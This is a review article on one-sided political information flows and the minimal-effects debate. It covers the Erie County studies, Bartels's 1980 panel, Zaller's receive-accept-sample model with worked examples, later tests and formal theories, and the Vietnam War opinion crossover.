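# One-sided information flows and opinion change without competing messages

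## What one-sided messages and minimal effects are

A one-sided information flow is a period in which nearly all the messages the public receives on an issue favor the same side. Researchers find that ordinary campaigns, in which rivals send competing messages, persuade rather few people despite spending enormous sums. Yet opinion on some issues has moved by tens of points, occasionally within weeks. Political scientists study one-sided flows partly because of this contrast.

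Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, put advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections at more than $12 billion, using figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. A Senate race in Texas accounted for $600 million of that. Republicans spent $5.51 billion and Democrats $5.11 billion, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two years earlier, Democrats spent more on advertising and lost the presidency, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Take Both Chambers as Republicans Outspend Them on Ads* (2026). These results don't prove the ads were useless, since the side that spent more might have done worse without them.

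Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, reports a large shift in how a panel of Americans rated President Jimmy Carter's handling of Iran, where militants were holding American hostages. The average rating fell from 57.2 to 33.6 on a 100-point scale between February and June 1980. Gerald Ford's popularity also dropped quickly, and stayed down, when Democrats attacked him for pardoning Richard Nixon, according to reading notes on the political scientist John Zaller at adambrown.info. It is hard to say how much of either fall was due to messages, because Ford had in fact issued the pardon and a mission to rescue the hostages failed in April 1980. More generally, Bartels notes that researchers usually cannot use national trends to separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the events it covers.

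One proposed solution to the puzzle is that rival campaigns persuade people in opposite directions, so opinion ends up roughly where it began. If that is right, opinion should move much further when the public hears only one side.

### How researchers came to expect minimal effects

"Minimal effects" refers to the finding that campaigns change few people's votes or opinions. Histories of the subject often begin with a more fearful period after the First World War, when, as Krugman put it in an article on television advertising, people assumed that "exposure equaled persuasion". Mutz (2012) thinks, in *The Great Divide*, that this history is mostly a straw man. Scholars between the wars did worry about propaganda, and an Institute for Propaganda Analysis sent schools material on how to recognize it. But historians have trouble finding a scholar from that period who claimed to have evidence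 of massive effects. The studies of the 1940s therefore had hardly any earlier measurements to overturn.

Those studies came from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues at Columbia University. They interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly between May and November 1940, while Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie competed for the presidency. The best-known figure is 8 percent, which Mutz gives as the share who ever changed their minds. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, by Lowery and De Fleur, gives a fuller breakdown that shows somewhat more movement. About half of the voters had made their choice by May, before the parties had nominated anyone, and kept to it. Another 28 percent decided later in the campaign, and 15 percent started with a choice, became undecided and then returned to it. The 8 percent switched from one candidate to the other.

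Lazarsfeld's team called this last change conversion and distinguished it from two less visible effects. Activation, which they put at about 14 percent, moved undecided people to the side that their income, religion and place of residence already suggested. Reinforcement kept decided voters where they were by supplying them with arguments against the other party's messages. It applied to more than half the sample, and Lowery and De Fleur think it mattered more than conversion, because partisans without those arguments might have wavered or switched. If so, each party's campaign had a considerable effect that never appeared as changed votes. These data can't show how large that effect was, because nobody in Erie County lived through a campaign in which only one party sent messages.

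The few who switched had paid very little attention to political media, so it was hard to attribute their switch to the media. Even in the last twelve days of the campaign, only 54 percent of respondents had listened to a political talk on the radio, and 51 percent had read a front-page campaign story. Most people who followed the campaign closely were already committed, while uncommitted people paid it little attention. Mutz finds the same pattern in recent elections.

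Later work mostly agreed. Oberschall's *Paul Lazarsfeld's Understanding of the 1948 Electoral World and 2020* (2022) summarizes the Columbia group's study of the 1948 election, which found that voters were neither the rational deciders of economic theory nor puppets. Television did not change the conclusion much, and a well-known study of the 1970s was subtitled *The Myth of Television Power in National Elections*. In the 1980 election, attitudes from before the campaign accounted for 80 percent of the variation in vote choice, a result that Iyengar and Simon treat as typical of the literature in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*. Pacific Standard's *If Campaign Effects Are Minimal, Why Even Try?* describes a symposium on the 2012 election where the consensus was that the economy and other "fundamentals" explained the outcome very well and the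 campaign had done very little.

This long run of agreement may be less impressive than it looks. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) repeat an old complaint by the sociologist Todd Gitlin that the Columbia data only partly supported the conclusion people drew from them. Mutz adds that the national election surveys, which began in the 1950s, put little effort into studying media effects because scholars already took the answer for granted.

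The finding is also narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns direct persuasion, above all of voters choosing between well-known candidates. Iyengar and Simon list other effects that campaigns produce quite reliably. A single thirty-second advertisement left experimental subjects better able to identify a candidate's position on an issue. Heavy news coverage of a subject also leads people to judge candidates by it, an effect called priming. Late in the 1980 campaign, a burst of news about the hostages got voters thinking about which candidate could control terrorism, which hurt Carter. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) reports that the few researchers who test how long persuasion lasts typically find that it fades fast, so a survey taken some weeks later could miss an earlier effect.

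### What noisy surveys and opposing news can hide

Bartels did not think that media effects were absent so much as badly measured. The 1980 panel consisted of 758 people who answered the same questions in February, June and September, and Bartels followed 37 of their opinions and perceptions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysis treats a person's opinion now as a weighted average of the earlier opinion and the new information that has arrived since:

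opinion now = *w* × earlier opinion + (1 − *w*) × message

Here *w* is the weight of what the person already believed. Survey answers are noisy. Somebody who gives Carter 60 in February and 50 in June may have answered a bit carelessly both times without changing their opinion. Bartels estimated that such noise made up about 40 percent of the variation in most of the opinion measures and about a quarter of the variation in reported television and newspaper use. Ignoring it makes people look far more changeable than they are. Correcting for it reduced the estimated share of the information behind September opinions that had arrived since February from more than 80 percent to little more than a third.

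Finding that opinions are more stable should make messages look stronger, because if new information has less weight, a message must be more distinctive to produce the same difference in opinion. Suppose regular viewers of television news end up 4 points away from non-viewers. If new information has a weight of 0.8, a message that differed by 5 points from what non-viewers heard would produce the gap. If its weight is one third, the message must have differed by 12 points. Bartels's corrected estimates generally followed this pattern, with messages on average about three times as distinctive as the uncorrected analysis implied. There were exceptions, such as people's overall rating of Carter, for which the correction made the television message look less distinctive.

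The corrected effects of television news on opinion averaged roughly 3 to 6 points, depending on the type of question, and newspaper effects were about half that. The correction does not mean that opinions moved three times as far as people had thought. The individual estimates are also imprecise. More than half were smaller than their standard errors, and the case rests on the pattern across many questions.

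The panel also contains examples of effects that canceled out. Watching television news lowered ratings of Carter's competence by an estimated 4.8 points between February and June, then raised them by 4.2 between June and September, so comparing only February with September would have shown almost no effect. Other effects canceled out in the election result because they affected both candidates about equally. Bartels concluded that consistent messages favoring one side would probably produce sizable changes over time, but he cited Zaller's work for that claim and did not try to show it with the 1980 panel.

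Mutz is not convinced by the measurement-error explanation. Survey measures of media exposure are at least as reliable as the opinion measures they are supposed to predict, and surveys with equally noisy questions do detect learning from the media.

The second point seems to deserve more weight than the first. Random noise in an outcome only makes an estimate less precise, whereas noise in an explanatory variable biases it, and much of Bartels's correction deals with noise in people's earlier opinions. Bartels never claimed that better statistics would eliminate every null result. Opinions about presidential candidates are already firm when the campaign begins, and the news only occasionally contradicts them sharply.

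### Kinds of flow and kinds of effect

How far messages can cancel each other out depends on the balance between the sides. In a two-sided flow, opposing messages of comparable strength reach the public. The 2026 midterms fit this description nationally, with Republicans accounting for about 52 percent of the two parties' combined ad spending. In a lopsided flow, the public hears both sides but hears much more from one. California's Proposition 50, a 2025 measure to let the legislature redraw congressional districts, probably produced a lopsided flow, since the Brennan Center describes its funding as heavily lopsided in favor of the measure. In a one-sided flow, the public hears almost no opposing messages.

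These are differences of degree, and money is only a rough guide to them, because news and conversation also carry messages and some campaigns persuade better than others. National totals can also mislead about what a given voter hears. Iyengar and Simon point out that Bill Clinton's advertisements did not appear in California in 1992, because George Bush had conceded the state, while viewers in contested states saw many of them.

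An effect can be net, total or marginal. Suppose support for a policy would stand at 50 percent if nobody campaigned. One campaign raises it by 5 points and a rival campaign lowers it by 5. The net effect, which is the combined change from all sides' messages, is 0. The total effect of one side is the difference between actual opinion and what opinion would be if that side had said nothing. Support would be 45 percent without the first campaign and 55 percent without the second, so each has a total effect of 5 points, in opposite directions. The marginal effect is the change caused by one more message, with everything else held fixed. If the first campaign has already shown its advertisement a thousand times, one more showing might add a hundredth of a point, or nothing.

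In symbols, let *y*(*a*, *b*) be support when the first campaign sends *a* messages and the second sends *b*. Then:

- net effect = *y*(*a*, *b*) − *y*(0, 0)
- total effect of the first campaign = *y*(*a*, *b*) − *y*(0, *b*)
- marginal effect of the first campaign = *y*(*a* + 1, *b*) − *y*(*a*, *b*)

The example assumes that the two campaigns' effects add together, which they may not. If hearing the rival also helps people resist the first campaign, that campaign might gain 5 points against an active opponent and 12 against a silent one.

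The net effect would be 0 if both sides' total effects were 5 points, and also if both were 0. Zaller's view, as Mutz presents it, is that the total effects are huge and that a candidate who stopped advertising would lose in a landslide. The billions that campaigns spend are weak evidence for this view because, Mutz argues, campaigns mostly do not know what works. Consultants credit everything a winner did and blame everything a loser did, and they have little reason to run experiments that might discredit the service they sell. Candidates also have a reason to advertise even if the ads persuade no one, since staying off television makes them look less serious to donors. Better evidence would come from cases in which one side's messages were actually missing.

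Messages can be one-sided because the other side's leaders agree with them, because that side lacks the means to compete, or because somebody silences it. The reason affects what one can infer about the messages' effect on opinion. Leaders sometimes withhold objections because they expect an attack to fail, a concern that the notes on Zaller raise about presidential scandals. Public opinion then shapes the messages as well as being shaped by them. Lack of means raises a similar problem. Zaller studied House races in which one candidate had a far larger budget than the other, but Mutz objects that the richer candidate was usually more popular to begin with, and that name recognition alone can win votes in obscure races. Censorship depends less on what the public already thinks, though people living under it may not tell an interviewer their real opinion.

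If one actor's AI systems persuaded far better than anyone else's, its rivals might be unable to compete, even if they disagreed and were free to speak. Would public opinion then stay about where balanced competition keeps it, or would it move as far as it has when the public heard only one side?

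## How the receive-accept-sample model turns messages into opinions

Judging whether rival messages offset each other requires an account of how a single message affects one person. The usual starting point is the receive-accept-sample model from Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In this model, a message affects what someone tells a pollster only if the person takes it in, accepts it and thinks of it when answering.

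Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, says his book's achievement was mainly to bring together ideas that had been in separate literatures for a decade or more. The distinction between receiving a message and accepting it goes back to Philip Converse and William McGuire in the 1960s. Fournier, Cutler and colleagues (2005), in *Who Responds to Election Campaigns?*, mention conflicting findings that this distinction helps explain. Some psychologists had found that people with high self-esteem were easier to influence, and others had found that they were harder to influence. Both can be right if self-esteem makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it.

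### The four axioms

Zaller (1992), in *Information, predispositions, and opinion*, calls every opinion "a marriage of information and predisposition". In the receive-accept-sample model, a consideration is a reason stored in memory that inclines a person to one side of an issue. Predispositions are the stable values and party loyalties that govern which messages a person accepts. Political awareness is how much political information a person takes in and understands. Researchers usually measure it with factual questions about politics, which are a better predictor than education or reported news-watching of who has absorbed a piece of news.

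The model rests on four axioms, which *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* (Magazinnik 2020) quotes. Under the reception axiom, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to encounter and understand messages about it. Reception requires understanding, so someone who half-hears a speech about tariffs and couldn't say which side the speaker took has not received it. In practice, Zaller used general political awareness as a proxy for engagement with a particular issue. This assumes that people who know little about politics don't know much more about the few issues they care about. *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* (Enns 2007) cites a passage in which Zaller argues roughly this.

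According to the resistance axiom, the most distinctive of the four, people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they have enough background information to notice the conflict. A conservative who doesn't realize that a proposal comes from the left, or that it conflicts with conservative principles, will accept it about as readily as anyone else. The quality of the argument plays no separate role in the axiom.

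The other two axioms concern how people answer survey questions. The accessibility axiom is that people retrieve a consideration faster if they have recently thought about it or something related. The response axiom is that they answer by averaging the considerations accessible at that moment. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe this as sampling. People call to mind some of their ideas, oversampling those that the questionnaire or recent events have made salient, and use them to choose an answer. Zaller and Feldman think most answers do not reveal anything one could call a true attitude.

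Bartels treated the noise in his 1980 panel's answers as error around an opinion that each person really held. If Zaller and Feldman are right, people often don't have a single opinion to measure, and someone with reasons on both sides can give different answers in February and June without being careless either time.

*Opinion polarization in the Receipt-Accept-Sample model* (Kułakowski, 2018) defines the probability of a favorable answer in the sampling step as the accessibility of the favorable messages in a person's mind, divided by the combined accessibility of the favorable and unfavorable ones. Suppose a woman has accepted four messages in favor of a trade agreement and six against it, all equally easy to recall. She supports the agreement with probability 4/10, or 40 percent. Over the next month she accepts six more favorable messages and no unfavorable ones, which raises the probability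 to 10/16, or about 63 percent. If the older messages have meanwhile become half as easy to recall, the probability is 8/11, or about 73 percent.

She still has all her reasons against the agreement, but they make up a smaller share of what comes to mind. When the messages stop, the newer considerations gradually lose their advantage in recall, and her support drifts back toward 63 percent, though not to 40. This may partly explain why persuasion fades so quickly in the studies that measure how long it lasts.

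### Reception times acceptance

For one message, the first two steps combine in a product:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance given reception)

Kułakowski gives the form that Zaller used for each factor. Both are logistic curves, S-shaped curves that keep a probability between 0 and 1. With *W* for a person's awareness and *P* for the person's predisposition to accept the message, they are:

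- Pr(reception) = 1 − 1 / (1 + *f* + exp(*a*₀ + *a*₁*W*))
- Pr(acceptance given reception) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*₀ − *b*₁*W* − *b*₂*P*))

In the first formula, *a*₀ is the intensity of the message and *a*₁ is how strongly reception depends on awareness. The term *f* sets a floor on the probability of reception, because some messages reach nearly everybody. If *f* is 0.25, even the least aware person has at least a 20 percent chance of receiving the message. In the second formula, *b*₀ reflects how credible or difficult the message is, *b*₁ is the effect of awareness, and *b*₂ is the effect of predisposition. Normally *b*₁ is negative, so acceptance falls as awareness rises.

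The second formula doesn't quite match the resistance axiom. Awareness and predisposition are separate terms in the formula, so extra awareness reduces the odds of acceptance by the same proportion for everyone, including people whose values favor the message. The axiom implies that awareness should make only opponents more resistant. Capturing this requires an additional term that multiplies awareness by predisposition, and direct tests of the model check for such a term.

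Awareness raises the chance of receiving a message and lowers the chance of accepting it, so its overall effect depends on the size of each change. The table below compares three groups that differ only in awareness. The reception values for the least and most aware groups, 0.1 and 0.9, are Zaller's own. In the first case, the message conflicts with people's predispositions, and more aware people notice the conflict. In the second, nothing about the message prompts anyone to resist it.

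| Awareness | Reception | Acceptance, if it falls with awareness | Change | Acceptance, if nobody has cause to resist | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

When the most aware people mostly reject a message, people with moderate awareness change their opinions most. The least aware would accept the message but rarely hear it, and the most aware hear it but mostly reject it. When the groups differ only in how likely they are to hear the message, the most aware change their opinions most.

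To turn these probabilities into poll results, one applies them to the people who don't yet hold the opinion. If support starts at 40 percent in every group, the new level is 40 percent plus the probability of change times the remaining 60 percent. With three groups of equal size, overall support rises to about 51 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. The message is equally loud in both and nobody argues against it in either, yet opinion moves more than twice as far when it gives people no cause to resist. (Support can only rise in this version because there is no opposing message. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, had already worked out a version with two.)

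The middle group's lead in the first case also depends on the message's intensity, *a*₀. Suppose *a*₀ increases enough to raise reception among the least aware from 0.1 to 0.5. By the same formula, reception in the other groups rises to 0.9 and 0.99. With acceptance still at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the probabilities of change are 0.45, 0.54 and 0.20. A second increase of the same size raises reception among the least aware to 0.9. They then become the most likely to change, with a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.59 and 0.20 in the other groups. Enns notes that Zaller's model predicts a strong response from the least aware when a one-sided message is easy to learn.

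In the model, who is most persuadable depends on how much publicity a message gets and whether it provokes resistance. A message that provokes resistance mainly moves moderately attentive people if it gets little publicity, and inattentive people if it gets a great deal. A message that provokes no resistance moves attentive people.

### Why it matters whether leaders agree

People usually get the background information they need to resist a message from cues, such as a report that one party supports a bill and the other opposes it. Few voters can work out for themselves whether a change to trade law is conservative, but many know which party supports it.

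When leaders of both parties back a policy, attentive liberals and conservatives both hear people they trust recommend it, and neither group gets a cue to reject it. Support should then rise with awareness in both groups, as in the second case in the table. Zaller calls this the mainstream effect.

*The mainstream and polarization effects* (1992) gives an example from late summer 1971, when President Nixon suddenly announced wage and price controls. The controls were a major departure from his administration's policy, and commentators across the political spectrum praised them. Columbia University happened to be surveying political activists at the time. Almost overnight, support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent, while support among Democratic activists, who already tended to favor controls, hardly changed. Gallup polls taken before and after the speech showed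 that the public as a whole became about 10 points more favorable.

Support for price controls rose 45 points among Republican activists and 10 points among the general public, which fits the prediction that the most attentive people change their opinions most. But the activists were also unusually loyal to Nixon, and the general public included Democrats, some of whom presumably supported price controls before Nixon did. Comparing attentive Republicans with inattentive ones would better isolate the effect of attention.

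When leaders split, the model predicts polarization instead. Suppose Democratic leaders promote a policy and Republican leaders condemn it. Highly aware people receive the Democratic message with probability 0.9. Democrats among them might accept it with probability 0.9 and Republicans with probability 0.1, which makes their probabilities of change 0.81 and 0.09. The least aware people receive the message with probability 0.1 and don't know whose it is, so members of both parties accept it with probability 0.9 and have a 0.09 probability of change. The message therefore divides highly aware partisans much more than the least aware. The Republican message has the same effect in the opposite direction.

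Opinion on the US budget deficit shows this pattern clearly. In graphs that the political scientist Michael Tesler made for Zaller's 2012 article, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important in December 2007, when George W. Bush was running one. By December 2011, Barack Obama was running one, and Republicans were the more worried party. Both the gap and its reversal were largest among the best informed. Unemployment was much higher in 2011 and many economists favor deficits in a slump, which could justify the Democrats' change of mind but doesn't explain why Republicans moved the other way.

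If the model is right, silence from the other side's leaders helps a message because their followers hear neither counterarguments nor a cue to resist it. But a message's source can also be a cue. If everyone knows that a campaign comes from the Republican Party, attentive Democrats may reject it even if Democratic leaders say nothing. A one-sided flow should therefore change attentive people's opinions more when it comes from both parties, or has no obvious party behind it, than when one party openly runs it.

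### Tests of the two steps

Many studies of persuasion do not really test this model. Fournier and colleagues complain that researchers tend to merge reception and acceptance into a single measure of political sophistication, then check whether moderately sophisticated people change their opinions most. That pattern would fit the model, but it wouldn't show that either step works as Zaller described.

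Canada's 1988 election allowed a more direct test. The campaign was almost entirely about a free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used a survey of 3,609 voters, with about 80 new people interviewed on each of the campaign's 47 days. They counted a voter as having received the parties' messages if the voter knew which parties and leaders wanted closer ties with the United States.

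Reception worked about as predicted. In the top third of political awareness, 65 percent knew where the parties stood, compared with 30 percent in the bottom third, and people's predispositions made no difference. Dobrzynska and Blais had expected the gap to widen during the campaign because the issue was new and technical, but it did not.

The results for acceptance fitted the model less well. Among people who had received the messages, predispositions strongly predicted opinion on the agreement, but no more strongly among the highly aware than among the less aware. The interaction between awareness and predisposition was statistically insignificant and had the wrong sign. People predisposed against the agreement turned against it at every level of awareness. Their estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign from 0.68 to 0.02 in the low-awareness group and from 0.56 to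 0.01 in the high-awareness group. Dobrzynska and Blais concluded that on the central issue of an election, anyone attentive enough to receive the messages can tell which ones fit their values.

This result seems less damaging to the model than it first appears, because the acceptance test included only people who knew where the parties stood, and that knowledge is more or less the cue that the resistance axiom requires. When everyone in the sample has the cue, general awareness can do little more to help them resist. Zaller had also written that awareness helps people resist only when an issue's significance is somewhat obscure, and seven weeks of argument about free trade may have made its significance clear.

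Dobrzynska and Blais anticipate this sort of defense and object to it. Zaller's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and there is no agreed way to measure either, so a defender can look at the results first and then decide what the messages must have been like. They have a point, particularly because the model is complex. Kułakowski counts at least eight free parameters in it. Fournier and colleagues point out that awareness appears six times in Zaller's equations for two opposing messages, and that only two of the six terms are statistically significant even in a simplified version.

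Their own test used a survey of 2,252 eligible voters in Ontario's 2003 provincial election. They kept the two steps but measured acceptance by voters' ambivalence, meaning how far they had reasons to support more than one party. Advertisements, debates, news coverage and polls mostly affected voters who were both well informed and ambivalent. This supports the idea that persuasion needs both reception and acceptance, but it also suggests that awareness is a poor guide to acceptance. Zaller had partly recognized this, since in his own equations for elections he measures resistance by the strength of people's partisanship and by the balance of what they like and dislike about the parties. The Ontario result also does not fit easily with the one from Erie County in 1940, where the few voters who switched had paid hardly any attention.

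Enns raises a more basic objection, that the number of messages people receive may not matter. Suppose news on an issue contains 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones. Someone who receives a tenth of them gets 2 liberal messages and 1 conservative one, while someone who receives nine tenths gets 18 and 9. Two thirds of the messages are liberal in both cases. If people respond to that proportion, the probability of reception makes no difference, and the most and least aware should change their minds at the same time and in the same direction. Enns finds this pattern in American opinion on defense spending between 1973 and 1989 and on the president's handling of the Vietnam War.

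Parallel movement doesn't completely rule out Zaller's account. Everybody can respond to a war going badly, and groups can move in the same direction but by different amounts. In a truly one-sided flow, Zaller's account predicts that attentive people will move further. Enns's argument gives no reason to expect this, because the proportion of favorable messages is 100 percent for anyone who has received even one. The case of Nixon's price controls suggests that the attentive do move further, with the reservations above.

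### The 2025 formal theory

Zaller's statistical equations describe how the probability of opinion change varies across people, and researchers estimate the coefficients from surveys. Diermeier and Schnabel's *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion* (*Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, 2025) starts from assumptions about a single person's opinion and derives Zaller's patterns as theorems. It also uses the theory to explain priming, framing and slanted news coverage.

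In their theory a person expresses one of two opinions, 1 or 0. The person's attitude *a* is a weighted sum of considerations, positive for those that favor 1 and negative for those that favor 0, with larger weights on the more accessible ones. Attention to the issue is *β*. The probability of expressing opinion 1 is

*μ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*βa*))

With no attention, *μ* is one half, so the answer is a coin flip regardless of the person's considerations. As attention grows, the answer follows the attitude more reliably. An outside influence such as the media adds *B* to the attitude, and the person's susceptibility is how much *μ* rises for a small increase in *B*.

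The *Online Appendix to A Formal Theory of Public Opinion* (2024) contains the proofs, including one that susceptibility rises with attention and then falls. For somebody with *a* = 1 and no outside influence so far, susceptibility is about 0.12 when *β* is 0.5, peaks at 0.22 when *β* is about 1.54, and falls to 0.07 when *β* is 4. The same pattern appears in the first case in the table, where the middle group moved most.

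The hump has a different cause, however. In Zaller's model, the most aware people recognize an unwelcome message and reject it. Here, the most attentive people already give the same answer nearly every time, so a small push in either direction rarely changes it. The formula for susceptibility doesn't require them to recognize where the push comes from. Finding a hump in a survey therefore isn't enough to show that partisan cues protect the well informed.

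The hump disappears when the outside influence exactly cancels the person's own attitude, so that *B* = −*a*. Susceptibility is then *β*/4, which keeps rising with attention. Attentive people are hard to sway with a small influence, but one large enough to make them indifferent leaves them easier to sway than anyone else.

Another proof shows that attention alone is enough to produce polarization if people already have opposing attitudes. If half the public has *a* = 1 and half has *a* = −1, the gap between the two halves' probabilities of expressing opinion 1 is zero when nobody pays attention, 0.46 when *β* is 1 and 0.91 when *β* is 3. These proofs derive what follows from the assumptions, so they show that Zaller's patterns are consistent with each other but add no new evidence that the patterns are real.

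Kułakowski had earlier simplified the model more drastically, using one free parameter instead of eight. Each message is a point on a map of political positions, and a person can take in a new message only if it lies close enough to one they have already heard. People who can take in only very close messages start with whatever happens to be nearby, then most easily absorb others like it. In simulations, these people were more likely to hold extreme opinions, at least for a while, even though the messages were random and balanced.

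### Whether citizens also weigh the arguments

A common objection to Zaller's model is that it makes citizens too passive. In the model, people absorb messages and check them against party cues, but do not think about whether the arguments are good. The political scientist Cindy Kam, in a review that Zaller replied to in 2012, accepted much of the model's psychology but pointed to evidence that people can process politics actively. Psychologists have found, for example, that engaged people come up with counterarguments to messages that conflict with their interests or earlier views.

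If informed people respond mainly to cues, a better argument will make little difference to them. Their opinions will depend on who seems to be behind a message and how often they hear it. But if they weigh content, a strong enough argument might win over informed opponents even when their party's leaders are against it.

Zaller answers that in the book he never denied that people can think for themselves, but questioned whether they do so in politics often enough for the model to include it. If independent thinking were common, we would expect well-informed people to stray from the party line more than others, because they are the best equipped to argue back. In a 2008 survey of registered voters, they strayed less. Zaller compared the views of the best-informed quarter of respondents on issues with no obvious connection. Of those who wanted to stay in Iraq, 89 percent did not favor government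 action on global warming, compared with 37 percent of those who wanted to pull out. Of those who did not favor government health insurance for all, 84 percent did not favor a handgun ban, compared with 45 percent of those who favored the insurance.

It is hard to think of a principle that would lead so many people from a view on Iraq to a view on the climate, and following party leaders is an easier explanation. But a survey taken at one time can't rule out that liberals and conservatives have different values, and that the better informed are better at working out what their values imply. Zaller acknowledges this and says that the 2008 figures contain no evidence about the effects of communication. He relies more on cases in which opinion followed changes in the messages, above all the Vietnam War.

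He also concedes that some of these opinions may be shallow. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. The model explains answers to survey questions, and a large shift in those answers may not produce a large shift in votes.

Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, may explain why both sides can find evidence. In two experiments, people who had some information about what a policy would do seemed to respond to it at least as much as to their party leaders' positions, and these party cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy. But Bullock adds that people rarely have even a little of this information. They may follow cues in most surveys because they have almost nothing else to go on. If so, someone who told them more about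 the policy could persuade them in ways that Zaller's model leaves out.

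## What happens when an opposing message arrives

The calculations above followed one message at a time, but Zaller (1992), in *Two-sided information flows*, observes that political messages are often heavily one-sided for a while but rarely stay completely so. During the Iran–Contra scandal, the news about secret arms sales to Iran was very bad for President Reagan, yet some Republican senators defended him and may have kept his approval rating from falling further. Zaller therefore models two messages at once. A dominant message moves much of the public in one direction, and a less intense opposing message, which he calls "countervalent", partly offsets it.

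### Three kinds of resistance

In Zaller's book, people can resist a message in three ways. In partisan resistance, which the resistance axiom describes, a person rejects a message after noticing a cue that it comes from the other side. Inertial resistance comes from a large stock of old considerations, which a few new ones can't change much. Countervalent resistance comes from opposing messages that the person receives during the same period.

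Only partisan resistance requires a person to reject a message. Someone who has followed the abortion debate for thirty years can find a new argument convincing and still give the same answer, because the argument is one reason among dozens. Someone who hears one good speech for a tax and another against it may accept both.

All three kinds of resistance tend to be stronger in people who follow politics closely. They recognize more cues, have stored more considerations and notice less prominent messages that other people miss. This makes it hard to tell which kind keeps well-informed people from changing their minds. Zaller admits in the book that he has no direct evidence that cues, rather than something else about these people, explain their resistance.

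If the other side stops sending messages, countervalent resistance disappears and partisan resistance may weaken because people get no new cues. Inertial resistance remains, at least until people forget what they heard earlier. How far a one-sided flow can move opinion therefore depends partly on how much people knew about the issue before the flow began.

### Counting considerations

Suppose a man has heard little about a proposed airport and remembers two reasons for it and two against. If every reason comes to mind equally easily, the probability that he supports the airport is 50 percent. He then accepts six messages in favor and none against. Eight of his ten reasons are now favorable, so the probability rises to 80 percent.

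Opponents of the airport start a campaign, and he accepts six of their messages too. The favorable share falls back to 8/16, or 50 percent. If he had accepted only three, it would have fallen to 8/13, or about 62 percent, so half as many accepted messages would have undone well over half of the other side's gain.

His neighbor has followed the issue for years and remembers twenty reasons on each side. After she accepts the same six favorable messages, with no reply, 26 of her 46 reasons are favorable, so her probability of support is about 57 percent. That is a rise of 7 points, compared with 30 for him. She would have to accept sixty unanswered favorable messages to reach 80 percent.

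Suppose both campaigns run, and the man and his neighbor each accept six messages from each side. Both end at 50 percent, so the campaigns have no net effect on either. But if the airport's supporters had said nothing, the man would have ended with 2 favorable reasons out of 10, or 20 percent, and his neighbor with 20 out of 46, or 43 percent. The total effect of the supporters' campaign is therefore 30 points for him and less than 7 for her.

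A poll that finds no change can't show whether rival campaigns had large effects that cancelled out or had little effect at all. The cancelling-out explanation implies large hidden effects on issues that are new to people. On old issues, or with candidates whom everyone has known for years, each side's effect may be small.

The example leaves out that newer reasons are easier to recall, which would make both people move somewhat further after a one-sided campaign. It also treats every accepted message as a new reason, which is more doubtful because six showings of the same advertisement may give a person only one reason.

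### Who changed their minds about Vietnam, and when

Vietnam is the only case to which Zaller fully applied his model of two opposing messages. In August 1964, Congress authorized President Lyndon Johnson to use force there. The Senate voted 88 to 2 in favor, and nobody in the House voted against. According to Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of unsigned student notes, the most politically aware people were the most open to influence at this stage because they heard so little opposition. An antiwar message developed over the next few years.

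Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the Vietnam War, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Highly informed liberals and conservatives, who had nearly agreed at first, moved apart. As the antiwar message grew stronger, moderately informed people also turned against the war, whatever their values. The least informed people were late both to support the war and to oppose it.

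Differences in reception can explain why liberals moved in opposite directions. In the earlier example, a quiet message reached people of low, middle and high awareness with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a louder one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. If the louder message is for the war and the quieter one against it, the least aware are five times as likely to receive the pro-war message as the antiwar one. The ratio is 1.8 for the middle group and only 1.1 for the most aware. Moderately aware liberals were therefore still hearing mainly that the war was necessary, while highly aware liberals were hearing both sides and could choose the one that fitted their values.

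Zaller regards this crossover as his clearest evidence that opinion depends on competing messages. People thinking through their own principles does not easily explain why one group of liberals became more hawkish while another became more dovish, though it might have explained well-informed liberals and conservatives simply drifting apart. He also reports crossovers between supporters of Gary Hart and Walter Mondale in the 1984 Democratic presidential primaries, and in voting for Congress.

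The timing is less certain than the pattern. Zaller had surveys only every two years, so they show only that highly informed liberals turned against the war at some point between 1964 and late 1966. The early antiwar cue he mentions from a politician is Senator J. William Fulbright's 1966 hearings. But students and professors had organized hundreds of teach-ins about the war in the spring of 1965, and that August CBS News showed American marines burning villagers' homes. Some liberals may have turned against the war months before Fulbright's hearings.

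Whether opinion then moved before elites did depends on who counts as an elite. If the term covers anyone whose political statements reach a mass audience, it includes television correspondents and perhaps the teach-in speakers, so there was already an elite antiwar message in 1965. It is still disputed whether liberals needed a trusted political leader to tell them which side to take. If the television pictures were enough, the content of a message can persuade people without a party cue, which the model mostly does not allow for.

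Zaller identified hawks and doves with survey questions such as whether military strength or negotiation is the better way to keep the peace. Someone who had just heard bad news from Vietnam might give a more dovish answer to these questions too, so some of the apparent effect of values could be an effect of recent news. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Zaller found much the same thing when he identified liberals by how warmly they felt toward liberals as a group.

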